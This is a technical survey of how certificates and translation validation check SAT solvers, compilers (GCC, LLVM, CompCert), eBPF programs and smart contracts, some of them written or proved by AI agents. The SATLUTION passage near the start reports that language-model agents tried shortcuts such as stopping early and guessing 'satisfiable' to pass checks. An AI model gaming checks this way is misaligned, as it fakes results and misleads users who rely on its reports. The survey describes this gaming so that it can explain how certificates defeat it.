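Certificates are especially useful when AI systems write the solver, because perhaps nobody has read the code. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system in which language-model agents repeatedly rewrite whole SAT solvers. The agents started with five solvers from the 2024 competition and changed them over 70 rounds, adding more than 10,000 lines of code.

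Each new version had to compile and pass 115 simple tests before it ran on a larger set of formulas with known answers. The system checked every satisfying assignment against its formula, and a separate DRAT checker tested every proof of unsatisfiability. Only versions that passed went on to the speed tests. In total, four versions failed the checks on their answers or proofs, and 11 crashed on some formulas.

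In an earlier trial without fixed rules, the agents tried shortcuts such as stopping early and predicting that a formula was satisfiable. Requiring certificates makes such guesses useless, because a solver that guesses has neither a satisfying assignment nor a proof to show.

Yu and colleagues report that the versions that passed all the checks gave no wrong answers on the competition formulas. This result covers only the formulas tested, so a user with a new formula still needs a certificate for the answer.

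Certificates don't measure a solver's speed. Nine SATLUTION versions became significantly slower, which the system detected only by timing them. The best version solved 347 formulas from the 2025 competition, compared with 334 for that year's winner. These figures come from the researchers' own runs, in which the winner solved seven more formulas than in the official results. A certificate can confirm each "unsatisfiable" answer among the 347, but people have to rerun both solvers to confirm that one is better.

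An AI-written solver may also find answers well but prove them poorly. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had an AI coding agent build an SMT solver without any human-written code, using CaDiCaL for the SAT part. It handles only formulas about equality and unspecified functions, and during development it sometimes wrongly answered "unsatisfiable". The finished version solved 7,468 test problems, close to z3's 7,500.

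The agent had much more trouble making the solver write Lean proofs. Lean confirmed only 285 of about 4,200 attempts. In more than half of the attempts, an automatic Lean tactic failed to prove a step, and most of the rest ran out of time. Janota and Olšák found no erroneous proofs, so the failures are not evidence that the answers were wrong, but users can rely only on the solver's test record for those problems. Even the 285 confirmed proofs depend on a translator, also written by the agent, that turns the problem's assumptions into Lean axioms. An error in the translator could produce a valid proof about a different problem.

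Philipp had AI agents write the checkers too. A person reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs, which Isabelle and Verus checked. In a comparison on 29 proofs, the resulting LRAT checker ran about eight times faster than cake_lpr, but users must also trust the Rust compiler. The specification requires only soundness, and Philipp points out that a checker that secretly rejected some valid proofs would still meet it.

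## Checking each run of a compiler, from Signal to GCC

Most of the checkers described so far are compiled before they run, and a compiler can turn a correct source program into faulty machine code. If developers proved the compiler correct, they would have to redo the proof after every change to it. In 1998, Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman's *Translation Validation* proposed checking each run of the compiler instead.

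Their validator takes the source program and the compiled program and looks for a proof that the compiled program implements the source correctly. The compiler supplies no witness, so the validator has to find one. Pnueli and his co-authors divide this work between an analyzer, which searches for a proof and writes it down, and a proof checker simple enough that people can almost verify it by reading. If the analyzer fails, it outputs a counterexample, a run on which the two programs behave differently.

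To compare programs in two languages, the validator translates both into the same kind of mathematical model, a transition system. A state gives every variable a value, and the system specifies which states a run can start in and which can follow each state. The validator also needs a definition of "correct implementation" and a method of proving that the compiled program meets it. All of this has to be automatic, because few people would write a proof by hand after every compilation.

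### Refinement and simulation relations

Users observe only part of a program's state, such as its inputs and outputs. The target refines the source if the source allows every sequence of observations that the target can produce. The target doesn't have to be able to produce every sequence the source allows, because a source program may leave some choices to the compiler. C, for example, doesn't specify which function runs first in f() + g(). If f prints "a" and g prints "b", the source allows both "ab" and "ba", and a target that always prints "ab" refines it.

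A program can have infinitely many runs, so a validator can't compare them one at a time. A simulation relation reduces the problem to single steps. It pairs points in the source with points in the target and attaches conditions on the variables to each pair. The validator has to show three things:

- The conditions hold at the start.
- If they hold at one pair of points, they hold at the next pair that the programs reach.
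- They guarantee that the observations agree.

It follows by induction that every run of the target matches a run of the source.

### A loop without its multiplication

The source program below adds 4·i to a sum for each i from 0 to n − 1. Multiplication is often slower than addition, so an optimizing compiler may replace 4·i with a variable t that grows by 4 each time.

```
Source                     Target

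i = 0; s = 0;              i = 0; s = 0; t = 0;
while (i < n) {            while (i < n) {
    s = s + 4*i;               s = s + t;
    i = i + 1;                 t = t + 4;
}                              i = i + 1;
return s;                  }
                           return s;
```

Let i′ and s′ stand for the target's copies of i and s. Neither program changes n. The simulation relation pairs the two loop tests, under these conditions:

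> i = i′, s = s′ and t = 4·i

At the start, both counters and both sums are 0, and t = 0 = 4·0.

Suppose the conditions hold at some later test. Since i = i′, either both loops continue or both stop. If they continue, the source adds 4·i to its sum and the target adds t, which is the same amount, so the sums stay equal. Both counters then go up by 1, and t becomes 4·i + 4 = 4·(i + 1), which is again four times the counter.

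When the loops stop, the programs return s and s′, which are equal. For n = 3, both return 0 + 4 + 8 = 12, but the proof covers every n.

The user cares only about the sums, but the proof also needs the condition on t. Without it, t could have any value, so an iteration might make s and s′ differ.

Suppose a faulty compiler puts t = t + 4 before s = s + t. The target then adds 4·i + 4 where the source adds 4·i, and the proof fails. For n = 3 the faulty target returns 24. A test with n = 0 would miss the error, because both programs return 0.

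### How the Signal validator worked

Signal is a language for control systems that run indefinitely. A Signal program consists of equations about the values of variables at successive instants, and a variable can be absent at some instants. One short program reads a number, outputs it and counts down to 1 before reading the next. Given the inputs 3 and 5, it outputs 3, 2, 1, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1.

The compiled C program is a single endless loop. In each round it checks whether the last output was 1 or less. If so, it reads a new number; otherwise, it subtracts 1 from the last output. It then writes the result.

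The states of the two programs don't match exactly. When the output is 2, the input variable is absent in Signal, but the C variable still holds 3. The validator therefore treats the C variable as absent unless the program read a new value in that round. It also compares the programs only once per round, because the C program takes several steps to do what the Signal program does in one instant.

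No algorithm can find a suitable relation for every pair of programs. An algorithm can find one here because the Signal compilers always produce code with the same structure. The code has one main loop with no loops inside it, and each iteration corresponds to one instant. Inputs, outputs and stored values also keep their names.

Pnueli, Shtrichman and Siegel, in a second paper, *Translation Validation*, describe CVT, a tool that validates code from two industrial compilers. Each compiler had more than 20,000 lines and applied over 100 optimization rules, and its developers were constantly changing it. CVT could handle both compilers because it used very little information about how each one worked.

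A general theorem prover could not quickly prove the formulas that CVT needed, so CVT replaces each arithmetic operation with an unknown function and assumes only that equal inputs give equal results. The formulas then depend only on which values are equal, so CVT can test a few values for each variable instead of all the integers. This works because the Signal compilers leave most arithmetic unchanged. If a compiler rewrote a + b as b + a, CVT would fail to prove the translation even though it is correct, so a counterexample from CVT is not always evidence of a compiler bug.

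The French company SNECMA supplied a turbine controller that its engineers had divided into five modules, with about 6,000 lines of Signal and more than 1,000 variables in total. CVT proved all 2,355 conditions in about 12 minutes. Pnueli and colleagues admit that the approach is hard to judge from one example, but the test showed that validation could work on an industrial program.

### Necula's validator for GCC

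General-purpose compilers are harder to validate, because their input can contain any arrangement of loops and branches. Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, built a validator for the GNU C compiler, GCC. Zuck, Pnueli and colleagues (2003), in *VOC*, later set out a method for validating optimizing compilers.

GCC translates a C program into an intermediate language and then rewrites it in up to 13 passes. Necula's validator compares the code before and after each pass. It compares the function calls and returns, including the arguments, returned values and memory contents at each one.

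Necula didn't want to modify GCC, so the validator had to infer the simulation relation. It first expresses the results of each stretch of code between branches in terms of the values at the start of that stretch. This removes many superficial differences. For instance, two versions might calculate 5 + i and i·5 in different orders, using different variables, and then return the sum. The validator gets (5 + i) + (i·5) for both.

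The validator then goes through both versions in parallel. At each branch in the old version, it guesses whether GCC kept the branch, reversed it or removed it. It bases each guess on the order of function calls, the serial numbers GCC gives to instructions, and the line numbers GCC keeps for debugging.

Each guess leads to equations that must hold. For example, two matching branches must test the same condition. The validator works backwards from the returns and simplifies the equations with rules of algebra. In the loop above, it would start from s = s′ at the return. For this equation to stay true after an iteration, the source and the target must add the same amount, so t must equal 4·i, which is the missing condition. Nobody has to trust the guesses, because the validator accepts only if it can prove all the resulting equations.

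Necula ran the validator while compiling the 5,909 functions of GCC 2.91 and 2,627 functions from version 2.2 of the Linux kernel. The table gives his results for GCC on a 400 MHz computer.

| Pass | Branches it failed to match | Conditions it failed to prove | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying branches | 1.2% | 1.3% | 8.4 |
| Computing repeated expressions only once | 1.5% | 3.5% | 7.3 |
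| Optimizing loops | 3.0% | 3.2% | 17.3 |
| Assigning variables to registers | 0% | 0.1% | 9.9 |
| Reordering instructions | 0% | 0.01% | 8.8 |

Validating a pass took about four times as long as the pass itself. Writing out the intermediate code and reading it back in doubled the time. The validator has 10,500 lines, about as many as a typical GCC pass.

Necula treats the failures as false alarms, although he had made only a preliminary analysis of the logs. One pass over GCC produces about 1.6 million conditions, or 270 per function, so a failure rate of 3.5% would affect nearly every function if the failures were evenly spread. They cluster instead, because one wrong guess about a branch produces many false equations. Necula reports that for some optimizations about 10% of functions raise a false alarm, which for GCC would mean almost 600 functions to investigate.

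Necula also tried the validator on programs known to trigger two bugs in an older version of GCC, and it raised an alarm for both. One bug was in assigning registers and the other was in loop unrolling, which copies a loop's body so that the program tests the loop condition less often. The alarm for loop unrolling came with three false alarms, in a program of only 100 lines.

### What to do about an alarm

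Since every sound validator must sometimes reject a correct translation, an alarm means only that the validator failed to find a proof. The compiler may have made a mistake, or the validator may lack a rule needed for the proof. For example, it can't validate the loop above without a rule for rewriting 4·(i + 1) as 4·i + 4.

Necula intended his validator for people who test and maintain compilers. When it raises an alarm, it shows them which condition it couldn't prove. They can then look for an input on which the two versions of the code differ, which would reveal a compiler bug. If they can prove by hand that the versions agree, they can add the missing rule to the validator or record that the validator fails on this test case.

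Someone who only wants a working program can take the easier option of keeping the code from before the pass, which may run more slowly. Using the new code despite the alarm would mean trusting the compiler again.

Necula thinks the best way to reduce false alarms is for compilers to record what they change. When a compiler replaces 4·i with t, it has the condition t = 4·i available. It could output the simulation relation as a witness, much as LEDA's algorithms output witnesses, so that the validator would not have to guess the relation.

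### What acceptance guarantees

If a sound validator accepts a run, the target from that run refines the source, but only across the stages the validator compares. Necula's validator doesn't check GCC's parser or the final translation into machine code, so it can't detect errors in either.

The validator must also model both languages correctly. In one of Necula's examples, a loop writes to an array and repeatedly reads a separate variable g. GCC reads g once, before the loop, which is correct only if writing to the array never changes g. A write past the end of the array could change g, but that is undefined behaviour, for which the C standard imposes no requirements. The validator therefore makes the same assumption as GCC. The assumption is reasonable here, but because people design a validator's rules to match the compiler's, they can build the same misunderstanding of the language into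 both.

Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman planned a small separate proof checker, but Necula's validator has none, so its users also have to trust that the code applying the rules is sound. Necula argues that this code is easier to inspect than GCC, which is about ten times the size of the whole validator. Other researchers have since produced machine-checked proofs that some validators are correct.

Finally, the source program must do what its author wanted. If the programmer meant the sum to include i = n, the validator will still accept the translation, because both loops are wrong in the same way.

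### Proof-carrying code

Translation validation requires the source, so it doesn't help a user who receives only a compiled program from a stranger. George Necula and Peter Lee designed proof-carrying code, first published in 1996, for this situation. The supplier sends the program with a proof that it is safe to run, and the host computer checks the proof before running the program.

*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a version that Andrew Appel and three colleagues built for Sparc processors. The theorem to prove is that the program never executes an illegal instruction and never reads or writes memory outside a given range. To state this precisely, they define how each instruction changes the processor's registers and memory. Illegal instructions and attempts to read a forbidden address have no next state. A program is safe if it can never reach a state that has no next state.

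The trusted base has nearly 2,700 lines, of which 803 are the checker's C code. The other 1,865 define the logic, arithmetic, the processor and safety, with 1,465 of them describing the processor. The host must trust this description because an error in it could allow a valid proof about a processor that behaves differently from the real one. But leaving out an instruction can't make an unsafe program pass, because the checker treats missing instructions as illegal. For comparison, Appel and a colleague estimated that various systems for running Java programs had 50,000 to 200,000 lines of trusted code.

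A safety proof doesn't show what a program computes. The faulty loop that returns 24 instead of 12 uses no forbidden memory, so it could have a valid safety proof, as could a program that always returns 0. A proof of refinement would rule out both. It would also show that the target is safe if the source is safe and the observations include forbidden memory accesses. If the source is unsafe, the target may be too.

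With the weaker property, the host can write one safety policy for all programs. Checking safety can also expose compiler bugs. Necula and Lee's compiler, Touchstone, proved the type safety of its own output, meaning that the compiled program never misuses one kind of data as another. Necula reports that this revealed numerous bugs early on, some in code taken from mature compilers.

### Safety proofs in the Linux kernel

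The Linux kernel lets users load small programs written in a bytecode called eBPF, for tasks such as handling network traffic. Before the kernel runs a program, its built-in verifier checks that the program terminates and accesses memory safely. The verifier doesn't need proofs from the user, and it rejects some safe programs.

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example with an 800-byte buffer. The program writes u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800, and then writes at most 800 − u bytes directly after them, so the second write can't go past byte 800. But the verifier keeps a separate range for each number and records only that u and 800 − u both lie between 0 and 800. It therefore calculates that the second write might end at byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

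Sun (2025), in *bpf*, proposed a set of kernel patches that let users supply the missing proof. When the verifier can't confirm that an operation is safe, the kernel writes a formula stating that the program reaches the operation and breaks the safety rule. An SMT solver outside the kernel tries to prove the formula unsatisfiable, and the kernel checks the proof. Such solvers can have more than 500,000 lines of code, while the checker has about 5,000. With these patches, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 previously rejected programs. For the 800-byte buffer, the proof takes 33 steps, and the main one shows that u + (800 − u) = 800.

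Other researchers want the proof to cover the whole program, so that the kernel no longer has to analyse it. In *VEP*, Wu, Feng and colleagues ask programmers to annotate their C code, and a compiler carries the annotations over to the bytecode, where a small checker uses them. In *A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for Verifying eBPF Programs*, Hamza and Zavalia (2025) infer the certificates automatically.

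*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) proposes certificates that state a condition for each loop. The kernel would check that the condition holds when the loop starts, still holds after each iteration and is strong enough to show that every memory access is safe. This is much the same argument as in the loop example, applied to one program instead of two. Fink's prototype is preliminary and handles only some eBPF programs.

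A checker inside the kernel has to withstand attackers who write their own certificates. While formalising the checker from Sun's project, Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs. Some of the checker's rules were mathematically wrong, and for some steps it accepted the user's conclusion without checking it. Other bugs made the kernel access memory out of bounds. Cai and colleagues showed that an attacker could use forged certificates to get unsafe programs accepted.

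Their replacement, Keel, has machine-checked proofs in Lean that it accepts a certificate only if the formula is unsatisfiable, that it uses memory safely, and that it runs in time at most proportional to the size of its input. In their tests, it was 1.3 times as fast as the old checker. But users still have to trust the part of the kernel that writes the formula, as well as the C compiler that translates Keel into machine code.

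## Bounded translation validation of LLVM

LLVM is an open-source compiler for C, C++, Rust, Swift and other languages. It translates them all into one simple language, its intermediate representation (IR), and does much of its optimizing there. Hundreds of people contribute to its 2.6 million lines of code, too many to prove correct in practice. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that instead compares a function's IR before and after an optimization. Necula's validator for GCC had raised many alarms about translations that were probably correct. Alive2 is designed to raise no false alarms, even if that means missing some bugs.

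### From two functions to one formula

Alive2 relies on the SMT solver Z3, which finds values that make a formula true, reports that there are none, or gives up. Here the source and the target are the function before and after the optimization. Alive2 works in four steps:

1. It replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of the loop's body.
2. It translates the source and the target into formulas that give the result and the contents of memory for any input.
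3. It writes a formula that is true of an input exactly when the target does something on that input that the source doesn't allow.
4. It passes this formula to Z3.

If Z3 finds such an input, Alive2 reports the optimization as incorrect and prints the input as a counterexample. If Z3 reports that there is none, Alive2 reports the optimization as correct. Alive2 gives no answer if Z3 runs out of time or memory, or if the function uses a feature that Alive2 can't handle. For some unsupported features, it assumes that anything might happen at that point in the program. If a counterexample depends on this assumption, Alive2 names the feature instead of reporting the optimization as incorrect.

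### Undefined behaviour and poison

Like C, the IR has undefined behaviour, for example when a program divides by zero.

Other operations, including some additions that overflow, return a value called poison, which marks the result as meaningless but lets the program continue. Arithmetic on poison gives more poison, and a branch that depends on poison is undefined behaviour.

Poison lets the compiler calculate things early. Suppose a loop calculates x + 1 on every iteration and x never changes. The compiler can save work by calculating x + 1 once, before the loop. If the loop runs zero times and x is the largest possible number, the new program overflows where the old one didn't. This is harmless if the overflow only produces a poison value that nothing uses. If overflow were undefined behaviour, the compiler couldn't move the addition.

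Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, define refinement for such programs with three rules, which must hold for every input:

- If the source has undefined behaviour, the target may do anything.
- If the source returns poison, the target may return poison or any other value, but it must not have undefined behaviour.
- If the source returns an ordinary value, the target must return the same value and must not have undefined behaviour.

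### An example with 8-bit numbers

Suppose the source calculates x + 1 > x, where x is an 8-bit signed number (between −128 and 127) and the addition returns poison when it overflows. Suppose also that an optimization replaces the whole expression with "true".

| x | Source: x + 1 > x | Target: true | Does the target refine the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −128 to 126 | true | true | Yes, the values are the same |
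| 127 | poison | true | Yes, any value may replace poison |

The optimization is therefore correct, and the program no longer has to do the addition or the comparison.

The reverse replacement, from "true" to x + 1 > x, is incorrect. At x = 127 the source returns an ordinary value and the target returns poison, which breaks the third rule. If the program then branches on the result, it has undefined behaviour that the original program didn't have. Alive2 could report either x = 127 or a poison x as the counterexample, since a function's inputs can be poison. Lopes and colleagues say that many LLVM bugs come from developers who forgot that inputs can be poison.

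Whether replacing the source with "true" is correct depends on how the IR defines overflow. LLVM also has an ordinary addition that wraps around, so 127 + 1 gives −128. With that addition, the source returns "false" at x = 127, so the replacement is wrong.

### A miscompilation beyond the bound

Alive2 checks only inputs for which both versions finish within the unrolled iterations of each loop. In the example below, n is a non-negative integer.

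```
Source                     Faulty target

i = 0;                     return n % 16;
while (i < n)
    i = i + 1;
return i;
```

The source counts up to n and returns it. The target returns the remainder when n is divided by 16, which equals n as long as n is less than 16. At n = 16, the source returns 16 and the target returns 0.

If Alive2 makes only enough copies to cover 8 iterations, the formula leaves out every n above 8. Z3 correctly reports that no remaining input breaks refinement, so Alive2 reports the faulty optimization as correct. With enough copies for 16 iterations, Alive2 would find the counterexample n = 16.

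Lopes and colleagues recommend at least two copies even for optimizations that don't change loops. Some optimizations need as many as 64. For example, if the compiler combines 32 iterations of the old loop into one iteration of the new loop, covering two new iterations takes 64 old ones. But more copies make the formulas harder to solve. When Lopes and colleagues raised the number in their tests, total running time rose and Alive2 confirmed fewer optimizations, because more checks ran out of time or memory.

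"Correct" therefore means that, under Alive2's model of the IR, the target refines the source on every input for which both finish within the bound. The result also applies only to the number sizes in that function, so checking an optimization on 8-bit numbers doesn't show that it works on 64-bit numbers. In the 2021 model, calling another function never changes the caller's local variables, although a real call can if the caller has passed on their addresses.

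### What Alive2 found in LLVM

LLVM's test suite includes about 36,000 small functions that test changes to the IR. An ordinary LLVM test compares the optimizer's output with text that a developer wrote in advance, so it passes if the optimizer produces the same wrong output that the developer expected. Alive2 compares the output with the source function instead, so it can find bugs in tests that have passed for years.

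Alive2 reported 121 violations of refinement. Fifteen came from bugs in Alive2 itself or from tests that were meant to fail when an outside tool ran them. The largest group, 43 violations, involved "undef", a value that can be different each time the program reads it. If x is undef, x + x can be odd, so a compiler can't replace 2·x with x + x. LLVM's developers have since deprecated undef.

Lopes and colleagues traced the violations to their causes, left out some known bugs, and reported 47 new ones. By publication, 28 had been fixed, seven with patches by Lopes and colleagues. A companion paper by Juneyoung Lee and three colleagues, on how Alive2 models memory, reported 21 bugs in memory optimizations, some of which may be among the 47.

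One of the 47 bugs was in code that adds four numbers. The source calculated ((a + b) + c) + d, and LLVM rearranged this as (a + c) + (b + d) to do two additions at once. Take the 8-bit numbers a = c = 100 and b = d = −100. The source's running totals are 0, 100 and 0, so nothing overflows. But the target calculates 100 + 100, which is more than the signed 8-bit maximum of 127, so it returns poison. The fix was to make the target's additions wrap around. The two overflows then cancel out, and the target returns 0.

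To find out how many bugs Alive2 misses, Lopes and colleagues randomly chose 36 that other people had reported. Alive2 detected 29. Of the other seven, five depended on the false assumption about local variables, one involved an infinite loop, and one appeared only after about 65,000 iterations.

They also ran Alive2 while compiling five programs. In the largest, the database SQLite, LLVM's optimizations made about 12,200 changes to functions that Alive2 could compare. Alive2 confirmed 2,314 of these and found 38 violations. It ran out of time or memory on about 2,200, and about 7,500 used features that it didn't support. Someone compiling SQLite in 2021 would therefore have had a guarantee for fewer than a fifth of the changes.

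Most of the violations in the five programs occurred because LLVM replaced "if x then y, otherwise false" with "x and y". If x is false and y is poison, the original returns false but the replacement returns poison.

A user of Alive2 has to trust its 23,000 lines of code, the part of LLVM that reads the IR, and Z3. Alive2 accepts Z3's answer without the kind of certificate that the SAT Competition requires. While developing Alive2, Lopes and colleagues found six soundness bugs in Z3.

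### When the specification was wrong

An alarm shows that LLVM's optimizer is inconsistent with Alive2's model of the IR. Lopes and colleagues based the model on the LLVM Language Reference, which was written in ordinary English and sometimes vague, so they had to ask LLVM's developers what the rules were. The developers sometimes disagreed.

For instance, the reference didn't make clear how poison affects "select", the instruction for "if x then y, otherwise z". Lopes and colleagues identified at least five possible rules, and different parts of LLVM followed different ones. Two optimizations could each be correct under their own rule and still produce a wrong program when LLVM applied one after the other. No validator could determine which optimization was wrong until the developers agreed on a rule. They then had to write it into the reference and change the code that violated it. Lopes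 and colleagues wrote or contributed to eight patches to the reference.

In another case, Lopes and colleagues reported optimizations that broke a rule about rearranging the elements of a list. After discussing it, the developers changed the rule in the specification. Each of the two possible rules for reinterpreting a floating-point number as an integer made some of LLVM's existing optimizations incorrect, and in 2021 the developers hadn't agreed on either.

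The bug counts therefore include disputes about what the IR means as well as programming errors. Lopes and colleagues say they want LLVM to follow a consistent set of rules, which need not be their own. Whether a translation counts as "correct" thus depends on rules that the compiler's developers can still change.

### Validating the machine code

Alive2 checks changes within the IR, but not LLVM's backends, the roughly one million lines of code that turn the IR into machine code. In *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend*, Berger, Briles and colleagues (2025) describe arm-tv, a validator they built for the backend that produces code for 64-bit ARM processors, the kind used in Android phones and iPhones.

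Arm-tv translates the machine code back into IR, runs LLVM's optimizer to shorten the result, and uses an extended version of Alive2 to check that the shortened IR refines the original. It also checks that the code follows the conventions that let separately compiled functions work together, such as which registers a function must restore before it returns. Arm-tv lets registers with no guaranteed contents hold any value at the start of a function, so Z3 can search for leftover values that would make the compiled code behave incorrectly.

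In one bug, the source replaced one byte in a list of 16. Under the IR's rules, the new list is poison if the position is greater than 15. The backend compiled this to an instruction that wrote a byte at whatever position the program gave, even outside the list. A poison list can have any contents, but the program still isn't allowed to overwrite other data, and an attacker might be able to exploit such a write. The corrected backend reduces the position to a number from 0 to 15 before writing.

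Berger and colleagues found 46 new bugs between April 2022 and July 2025, and report that 41 have been fixed. Most of the bugs turned up when they ran arm-tv on programs that other tools had generated or altered at random. They found none in the 87,738 functions of SPEC CPU 2017, a standard set of realistic programs, although about 40% of those checks timed out. The 46 bugs show that the backend had many hidden errors, but not that these errors often affected ordinary software.

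One of arm-tv's alarms was about correct code. Some functions take a one-bit input that the caller must widen to 32 bits. LLVM's rule was to copy the bit into every position, which turns 1 into −1. ARM's rule was to fill the extra positions up to eight bits with zeros, which leaves it as 1. No documentation specified which rule to apply first. The backend's default mode followed LLVM's rule, while arm-tv and a second mode of the backend applied ARM's rule first, so arm-tv reported the default mode as wrong. LLVM's developers decided that the default mode was right, and arm-tv and the second mode had to change.

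Using LLVM's optimizer inside the validator makes the formulas easier for Z3 but adds a huge amount of code to the trusted base. Berger and colleagues traced a few alarms to the optimizer rather than the backend. An optimizer bug could in principle also hide a backend bug. They had first tried to write a separate optimizer, but it was complicated and much less powerful than LLVM's.

### Refinement proofs written by a language model

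A proof by induction can cover loops of any length, and a proof about w-bit numbers can cover every bit width at once. People rarely wrote such proofs for individual optimizations because writing them took too much work. Liao and colleagues have a language model, GPT-5.5, write the proofs and Lean's kernel check them.

The Trivet system first runs an ordinary program that writes the refinement theorem in Lean, splits it into cases, and proves the routine ones, such as those where the source has undefined behaviour. The program leaves gaps for the remaining cases. The model fills these gaps and tries again if Lean reports an error. At the same time, Trivet asks the model for a counterexample, which Lean also checks. Trivet accepts a proof of refinement only if it has no gaps, uses only Lean's standard axioms, and leaves the theorem and the two functions unchanged. The last condition prevents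 the model from proving something easier instead.

One of their loops divides by repeated subtraction. It starts with x = ⌊n/a⌋ and q = 0, then subtracts b from x and adds 1 to q for as long as x is at least b. At the end it returns q. The target returns ⌊n/(a·b)⌋ directly. For n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, the loop starts with x = 33, subtracts 4 eight times and returns 8, which is also ⌊100/12⌋. The proof depends on a condition that stays true throughout:

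> q + ⌊x/b⌋ = ⌊n/(a·b)⌋

At the start, q is 0 and the equation holds because ⌊⌊n/a⌋/b⌋ = ⌊n/(a·b)⌋. Each iteration adds 1 to q and subtracts 1 from ⌊x/b⌋, so the sum stays the same. When the loop stops, x is less than b, so ⌊x/b⌋ is 0 and q is the right answer. The proof holds without a bound on the number of iterations.

Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 148 optimizations based on real LLVM cases. It proved all 74 correct optimizations and refuted 73 of the 74 incorrect ones. The one it missed replaced a loop that adds x to a total n times with the product x·n. If n is 0 and x is poison, the loop never uses x and returns 0, but the product is poison. The model didn't find this input in five attempts.

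Liao and colleagues gave Alive2 two hours for each of the 30 correct optimizations that had fixed bit widths and no loops. Alive2 confirmed 20, and Trivet confirmed all 30. But they had chosen half of the 30 because Alive2 couldn't reach an answer within 10 seconds, so the comparison doesn't show how often Alive2 fails in normal use. On the other half, Alive2 took less than a second per optimization, while Trivet averaged about eight minutes.

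The prepared cases made the proofs much cheaper. When Liao and colleagues had the model write whole proofs by itself, it completed 47 of the 60 for correct optimizations without loops. Those 47 cost an average of $13.23 each, compared to $1.47 with the prepared cases. Checked counterexamples for loop-free code cost about 8 cents each.

A user of Trivet has to trust Lean's kernel, a Lean model of LLVM's instructions, and the program that writes the theorem, but not Z3, Alive2's code or the language model. The Lean model covers much less of LLVM than Alive2 does. It has no floating-point numbers or memory operations, and Trivet handles only simple loops that an optimization removes completely.

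### Refinement proofs for Ethereum contracts

Language models have also written refinement proofs for whole programs. The Ethereum blockchain runs programs called smart contracts, many of which control large sums of money. A compiler turns each contract into bytecode, which nobody can change after deployment. In *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026) had AI agents prove in Lean that the bytecode refines a readable specification.

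The agents completed proofs for all 35 contracts that the researchers tried, which total 11,146 lines of source code. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou measured the work in detail for nine of the contracts, using GPT-6 Astra for the proofs. Each proof took 6 to 35 hours. Four needed only the first prompt, and the others needed two to six prompts from a person. The longest proof has almost 200,000 lines. The researchers used two subscriptions at $200 a month and finished within one month, so there is no price for each proof. Later changes to a contract's source took less than two hours to handle, compared with 18 hours for the original proof.

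These proofs put no limit on how many times a loop can run. They exclude runs that use up their "gas", the fee paid for each instruction, because Ethereum cancels the effects of those runs. They also don't cover the events that a contract records. Four of the nine theorems have extra conditions. For example, one holds only if five stored addresses have the proper length, and another holds only if the amount of gas is below a limit millions of times higher than Ethereum allows.

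Users no longer have to trust the compiler or the agents, but they do have to trust a Lean model of the machine that runs the bytecode. The model had passed all the official tests for its version of Ethereum, but two agents got stuck on a bug in it. When a program read 264 bytes or more from memory, the model returned nothing. The specification required the full data, so the agents couldn't complete the proofs until the researchers fixed the model. Users have to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, because some calculations on long byte strings were too large for the kernel.

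Lean can't check whether the specification describes what the contract's owner wants. For contracts in Solidity, the main language for Ethereum, a script drafts the specification from the source code, so the draft can repeat the programmer's mistakes. An agent then completes the draft and compares it with the bytecode. In several cases the specification and the bytecode handled malformed inputs differently, and the researchers changed the specification to match.

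They didn't do this when the bytecode was clearly wrong. While checking the specifications of two contracts, the agents found a known compiler bug that random tests had missed. The bug could leave old data in storage when a contract replaced that data. The researchers recompiled both contracts with a corrected compiler, so those two proofs cover the new bytecode, not the versions already running on Ethereum.

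## Validated compilation in CompCert and seL4

Users of Alive2 or Necula's validator have to trust the validator's code. In *Formal Verification of Translation Validators*, Tristan and Leroy point out that a wrong program can still get through if a compiler bug coincides with a bug in the validator. Validators are also hard to test, because it is hard to find a good collection of wrong translations. In 2008 Tristan and Leroy published what they believed were the first validators with complete machine-checked proofs.

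CompCert is a C compiler written mostly in Rocq and proved correct there. It translates a program in a series of passes and has a proof for each one. Most of these proofs are about the code of the pass itself. For passes that rely on complicated heuristics, researchers have instead left the transformation unproved and proved that a validator, which compares the pass's output with its input, is correct.

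### From one run to every run

Let C be an unproved compiler pass and V a validator. Tristan and Leroy say that a target program T preserves a source program S if, whenever S has a well-defined meaning and stops with some result, T also stops with that result. They prove in Rocq that for all S and T:

> If V accepts (S, T), then T preserves S.

They then combine C and V into a new pass. It runs C on S to get T and runs V on the pair. If V accepts, the new pass outputs T, and otherwise it reports an error. This gives a second theorem:

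> If the combined pass outputs T for the input S, then T preserves S.

Tristan and Leroy call this theorem trivial, because the combined pass outputs T only after V has accepted it. But the theorem covers every successful run, even though V checks only one run at a time.

The guarantee doesn't cover runs that end in an error. Like other validators, V may reject correct code, and the user then gets no program. AbsInt's *CompCert Release 17.10* (2017) fixed a bug that made the compiler stop with an internal error during register allocation. Such a bug is inconvenient but doesn't contradict the theorem.

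If a compiler pass has the same input and output language, it could output the source program S unchanged when the validator V rejects the pass's result. The preservation theorem would still hold because the output would be identical to the input. This would work for reordering instructions but not for assigning variables to registers, because a processor can't run code that hasn't been through that pass.

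Only V has to be written in Rocq, where every function must provably terminate. C can be written in any language, and developers can change its heuristics without redoing a proof.

### Checking a reordered block

Many processors can work on several instructions at once. A compiler pass called a scheduler reorders instructions so that the processor has something to do while it waits for a slow one. In this example, the slow instruction loads a value from memory:

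```
Before                 After

a = load(p)            a = load(p)
b = a + 1              c = x * y
c = x * y              b = a + 1
```

The scheduler chooses the new order, using rules about which instructions read and write which registers. Tristan and Leroy's validator doesn't use those rules. Like Necula's, it uses symbolic execution, which expresses each block's results in terms of the values at the start. Here x₀ is the initial value of x, and M₀ is the initial contents of memory. Both blocks give the same results:

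- a is load(M₀, p₀)
- b is load(M₀, p₀) + 1
- c is x₀ × y₀

If the scheduler had moved b = a + 1 above the load, b would be a₀ + 1 in the new block, and the validator would reject it.

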